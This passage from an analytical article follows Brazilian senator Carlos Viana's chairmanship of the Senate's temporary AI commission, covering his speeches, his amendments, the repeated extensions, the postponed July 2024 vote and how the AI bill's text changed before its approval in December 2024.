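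Pacheco's support must have mattered too. He was president of the Senate, had proposed the commission and had written its main bill, so the commission was unlikely to get a chair he opposed. He and Viana represented the same state, and Gomes's thanks suggest that they had worked together on the commission. A working relationship is enough to explain these facts, and there is little evidence of a close alliance. The two had competed for the Senate in 2018, and Viana had then joined the party that ran a candidate against Pacheco in 2023, leaving it only on the day of the vote.

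An earlier interest in AI is the weakest explanation. In his 2024 report, Gomes lists ten AI bills before the commission, six of them from 2023 or earlier, and none is by Viana. Viana also wrote none of the 17 amendments to Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo's 2021 AI bill. The list would omit withdrawn bills and covers only AI, so Viana may have withdrawn an AI bill or proposed one on another technology, such as telecommunications.

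Other members had much stronger records on AI. Styvenson Valentim, who also belonged to Podemos and was a full member of the commission, had introduced two AI bills in 2019. If the chair had to go to Podemos, he would have been the better choice on expertise. Pontes, the former science minister, had taken part in an international group on AI. The best explanation for Viana's selection is that he already chaired the science committee and his party's position made him acceptable to both sides. He had received the committee chair when chairs were divided in March, partly because he had changed parties in February.

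### The contested election for the INSS inquiry

Viana became chair of the INSS inquiry in a contested vote at its first meeting, on 20 August 2025. He defeated Omar Aziz of the PSD, a party that had belonged to the Senate majority in 2023. Correio da Manhã (2025) described the choice of leaders as a turnaround. Viana had become chair of the AI commission by acclamation, which showed only that nobody objected to him, but at the inquiry he needed the votes of senators and deputies who had an alternative. His win showed that he could by then gain a chair without the kind of agreement that had given him the AI commission.

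After his election, Viana said he did not want to harm the current government or the previous one. The rapporteur was Alfredo Gaspar, a União Brasil deputy. In December 2025, Viana reported that the inquiry had heard 32 people in 51 meetings, and claimed that the publicity had contributed to ten arrests. Correio Braziliense reported that he wanted to look next at loans repaid directly from pensions.

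In the inquiry's last days, Rogério Correia, a Workers' Party deputy, accused Viana of protecting the Lagoinha Baptist Church from investigation, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). The accusation came from a political opponent in an election year. The inquiry was due to finish by 28 March 2026, and Gaspar had said he would need more time. The Supreme Federal Court blocked an extension and the inquiry closed that month, according to Comunidade Integrada Caruaru's *Senador Carlos Viana convoca coletiva* (2026), a blog post that misstates Viana's party.

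## How Viana ran the AI commission and what he said about AI

As chair of the commission, Viana spoke about AI mostly in short speeches at the start and end of its meetings. He seldom discussed particular articles of the bill, but he filed amendments to it, and these are more specific than the speeches.

### Viana's views on AI

At the first meeting, on 16 August 2023, Viana said that many AI applications can evolve without explicit human intervention, so their creators often don't know exactly how the algorithm works. He said this raised concerns about opacity, unpredictability and uncontrollability (Senado Federal, *1ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). He also mentioned racial discrimination in social programmes.

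In the speech, Viana argued for rules on transparency and responsibility, because people need to be able to trust a system that makes decisions about them. He added that nobody wanted to limit the development of AI, only to set limits that respect human life and private data. Although he used the word "uncontrollability", nothing else in the speech suggests that he feared machines escaping human control.

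On 12 September, Viana said in Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião* (2023) that the law should not make developers feel so intimidated or restricted that they left Brazil to work elsewhere. He was describing the next stage of the work. The Commission of Jurists had supplied the legal side, and he now wanted to hear from the people who build and use AI. He did not say that the jurists' draft would drive anyone away, or name a provision he wanted to drop. He took a favourable view of the industry, saying that developers themselves were very concerned about protecting data and avoiding discrimination.

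Viana repeated both points on 24 April 2024, when Gomes presented a preliminary text. He also compared AI law to environmental law, which in his view is always out of date by the time it passes because industry has moved on to new chemicals and processes. Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião* (2024) records him promising a law that would be a model for the world.

His amendments give a better idea of which side mattered more to him. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans the most dangerous and puts extra duties on those it classes as high-risk. Gomes went through the amendments on 4 July 2024, in Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião* (2024):

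- Amendment 3 concerned systems that assess how much debt a person can take on. Gomes accepted it in part and took these systems off the high-risk list.
- Amendment 57 dealt with the right to petition the authorities and the courts. Gomes discussed it with a similar one by Pontes, said that they sought to remove or limit the provision, and rejected both because the Constitution guarantees the right.
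- Amendment 58 would have changed the requirements for developers of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. Gomes rejected this too. His summary does not make clear whether it would have lightened the requirements.

The first two would have reduced the burden on companies, which fits the September speech better than the August one. Two amendments are weak evidence of a general outlook, but they show some specific changes Viana wanted.

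By July 2024 opponents were calling the bill censorship. On 9 July, in Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião* (2024), Viana promised that the text would contain no censorship and accused critics of making money on social media from the public's lack of information. He said the Senate was no place for that kind of circus ring. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator for Rondônia, objected to the phrase. Viana explained that a popular subject interests everyone while a populist one exploits fear, a distinction he said he had studied as a journalist, teacher and university researcher.

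Viana had himself helped to confuse AI with social media. At the first meeting, he brought up the nickname "censorship law", called it unfair and said the aim was to make social networks more responsible. He was probably thinking of a separate bill on online disinformation. Eleven months later, Gomes had to explain that the commission was not considering that bill.

Viana also talked more about sovereignty that July. He said that Brazil had a right and a duty to write its own law, and that no single sector would dictate the report. He said that if senators let them, "the various sectors will want to control this bill".

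Viana left the subject of copyright to Gomes in April and at the two July meetings on the text. On 5 December, in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião* (2024), he praised the final version for meeting very old demands from artists, copyright holders and journalists. His emphasis had changed, but the politics had too, since artists had by then campaigned publicly for the bill. At none of these meetings did he set out a position on AI in election campaigns, although the commission had held a hearing on the subject in October 2023.

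### A 120-day mandate that lasted 477 days

Request 722 gave the commission 120 days. Gomes's work plan allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions and 15 for writing the report. Pontes asked for several changes before the members approved the plan. One concerned a heading that paired innovation with the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertain risks justify restraint. He feared that Brazil would restrict something other countries allowed and end up importing it. Gomes accepted his suggestions.

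The commission held ten hearings from 17 October to 1 November 2023, according to the official log, Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023). Gomes had requested seven of them and Pontes three. Pontes also chaired most of them.

| Date | Step | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | First extension, 120 days | Requested by Viana |
| 24 April 2024 | Preliminary text | Gomes |
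| 14 May 2024 | Second extension, 55 days | Requested by Viana |
| 18 June 2024 | Formal report | Gomes |
| 4 July 2024 | Revised report | Gomes |
| 9 July 2024 | Vote called off | Viana |
| 17 July 2024 | Third extension, 60 days | Requested by Pacheco |
| 11 September 2024 | Fourth extension, 60 days | Approved by the full Senate |
| 13 November 2024 | Fifth extension | Requested by Pontes |
| 28 November 2024 | New version of the report | Gomes |
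| 3 December 2024 | Vote put off for 48 hours | Gomes |
| 5 December 2024 | Approval | The commission's members |

Gomes published the April text as a draft for comment, with suggestions due by 8 May (minutes in Senado Federal, 2024). In June Viana chaired a debate on the bill in the Senate chamber (transcript in Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). A week later Gomes read his formal report, and two senators asked for time to study it.

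Pontes wanted more hearings too, and the commission held three from 1 to 3 July. The last brought together the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, a voice actors' association, the banking federation and Google Brazil's head of government relations. Viana said on 2 July that the work was entering its final phase (Senado Federal, *18ª Reunião*, 2024).

Two days later he announced that the commission would vote at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 9 July. Pacheco wanted the bill before the full Senate in the week of 15 July.

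### The vote Viana called off

The meeting of 9 July began with an argument about procedure. Rogério said that Viana had improperly given members more time to study the report on 4 July, when only six members had registered as present, too few for a decision. Viana replied that he had granted the time at the 18th meeting and had only made a comment on 4 July. He was wrong on both counts. The log records the decision at the 16th meeting, on 18 June, and the transcript of 4 July shows that he granted the time again. This made no practical difference, because he had already decided against a vote.

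Viana told the members, "It is my decision, as chair of this commission." He had discussed it with Gomes that morning, and said nobody would vote until they had cleared up every disputed point. He reasoned that a very controversial bill would not pass the full Senate or the Chamber of Deputies.

He gave no new date at the meeting and did not mention the municipal elections, but Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024) reported the same day that he wanted the commission to vote after the elections, in October.

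Viana was about to run in those elections, for mayor of Belo Horizonte. Nobody at the meeting, including Viana, mentioned a possible conflict of interest. Only Gomes brought up the candidacy, explaining that Pontes had chaired most of the hearings because Viana's party had called on Viana to run, "which honours us greatly".

Still, the delay suited Viana as a candidate. A July vote would have associated him with a bill that some conservatives were calling censorship, three months before he sought conservative votes in Belo Horizonte. There were other reasons to wait, since the July recess was days away and many senators would spend the following months campaigning for allies. But the recess explains a delay only until August. There is no direct evidence that his own campaign influenced him.

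He was then absent for most of the extra time he had created. While he was away, the commission held one more hearing, on 4 September, about self-regulation and good practice, and Gomes handled the negotiations over the text. Viana returned to the chair on 28 November and congratulated Gomes on the work done during his own "four, almost five months of leave and absence" (Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião* (2024)).

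### The case for waiting and the case for voting

Izalci Lucas, a Liberal Party senator for the Federal District, made the fullest case for delay on 9 July. "I honestly don't know what the hurry is," he said. Citing a report from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), he argued that the bill would hold back start-ups and that their work would move to other countries. He said the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had spent five years on the subject. He also suspected that the Supreme Federal Court wanted the bill because of disinformation rather than AI.

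Rogério agreed that AI was the smaller part of the text. He said he had read it line by line and that the rest dealt with online networks and disinformation. He wanted to discuss his objections with other senators in private before the commission met again.

Viana gave Izalci the delay he wanted but rejected part of this argument. He said that every sector had already had a hearing, and that the CNI had got nine of the ten changes it asked for and then turned the tenth into a controversy. He said he was giving more time out of respect for the senators, not the lobbies. Viana also said that the law might need revising in two years, and Izalci answered that it would need revising the following week.

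Pontes's position is less clear. On 4 July he had asked for another period to let ideas settle, and on the 9th he congratulated Viana on the postponement, with reservations. He thought most senators didn't understand the subject. He also objected to fixing a list of high-risk uses in the law, because he thought the list would soon be obsolete. But he warned that the commission couldn't go on "as if it were an infinite loop".

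Rogério Carvalho, a Workers' Party senator for Sergipe, said that no law is perfect before people put it into practice, so the commission should make the necessary adjustments and "close this chapter", or Brazil would fall behind again. Gomes had been blunter on 4 July, when he said senators should at least move forward on what they had already agreed, because otherwise "it isn't negotiation, it's stalling, it's a boycott". He considered having no law the worst kind of regulation.

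Five days later Gomes defended the postponement. He said that the opposition had once had the votes to push a text through, and the government had later had them too, but neither had done so. He argued that if the commission approved the bill now, it would sit untouched over the recess and might then be shelved in the Chamber, like a bill on streaming services that the Senate had passed unanimously.

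Outside Congress, supporters of the bill blamed industry for the lack of progress. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, attributed the commission's failure to vote to lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and to resistance from the right. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), published on 3 December, backed Gomes's latest text despite what it called setbacks for workers' rights, and described the manoeuvring of powerful industrial sectors as "extremely worrying". The organisation had a stake in the result because its founder, Bruno Bioni, had sat on the Commission of Jurists.

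### What changed between July and December

Gomes's December version of the text demanded less of companies in several places than his July version did. This is the best evidence for judging these accounts, and it suggests that the delay was not only a way of stalling.

Companies no longer had to carry out a preliminary assessment of how risky their own systems were. Gomes announced on 28 November that the assessment had become a good practice, with incentives for companies that did it voluntarily.

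He also reversed some of his decisions. In July he had rejected an amendment by Izalci that removed large-scale use as a criterion for classing a system as high-risk. He accepted it in November, arguing that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data and the criterion could class too many of them as high-risk. He also came to accept part of an amendment by Rogério on the scope of the law. The new text exempted private, non-commercial use by individuals. It also exempted research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions.

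The most contested change concerned the systems that online platforms use to select, recommend and spread content. Under the July text, these systems were high-risk only if they could seriously threaten the principles of the law. By 5 December Gomes had taken them off the high-risk list, calling the earlier wording too generic. He also deleted an article that linked generative AI to the integrity of information, and added one against interpreting the law in ways that restrict free expression.

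Not everything became looser. The December text expressly banned AI systems intended to produce or spread child sexual abuse material.

The extra months therefore gave the July critics much of what they had asked for, and Izalci and Rogério can fairly say that waiting was worth it. Brasil de Fato's explanation that lobbying caused the delay also looks plausible, though the changes don't prove it. By December Gomes was thanking the CNI, the banks, the artists and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, for agreeing with the text. Viana correctly predicted that more time would produce a broader consensus, but Gomes made the concessions.

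Gomes removed the provisions on online platforms very late, in response to amendments filed after 28 November, when the total number of amendments rose from 149 to 198 in a week. A postponement of a few weeks might have been enough for that change.

### The final votes and the Chamber of Deputies

Viana wanted the commission to approve the bill on 3 December. According to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), staff added Gomes's latest text to the agenda at 12:40 that day, and the meeting was listed for 12:47. Congresso em Foco reported that senators from both the opposition and the government objected to two points in the report, and that Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond.

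The commission approved the bill on 5 December, 477 days after its first meeting. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024) describes a "symbolic" vote, in which the chair does not record each member's vote. Viana told the members beforehand that the report might not be everyone's ideal, but it was the one they had managed to agree on.

The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the bill as urgent, but senators asked for more time to read it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). They passed it the following week and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, as Tersandro Vilela reported in BSB Capital. The AI commission closed on 17 December.

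The Chamber has taken longer over the bill than the commission did. It put off a vote in June 2026, and deputies were still discussing the bill on 1 October. Gomes had feared such a wait, and five more months of negotiation in the Senate did not prevent it. Unless an amended bill returns to the Senate before 1 February 2027, Viana will not get to vote on it again.
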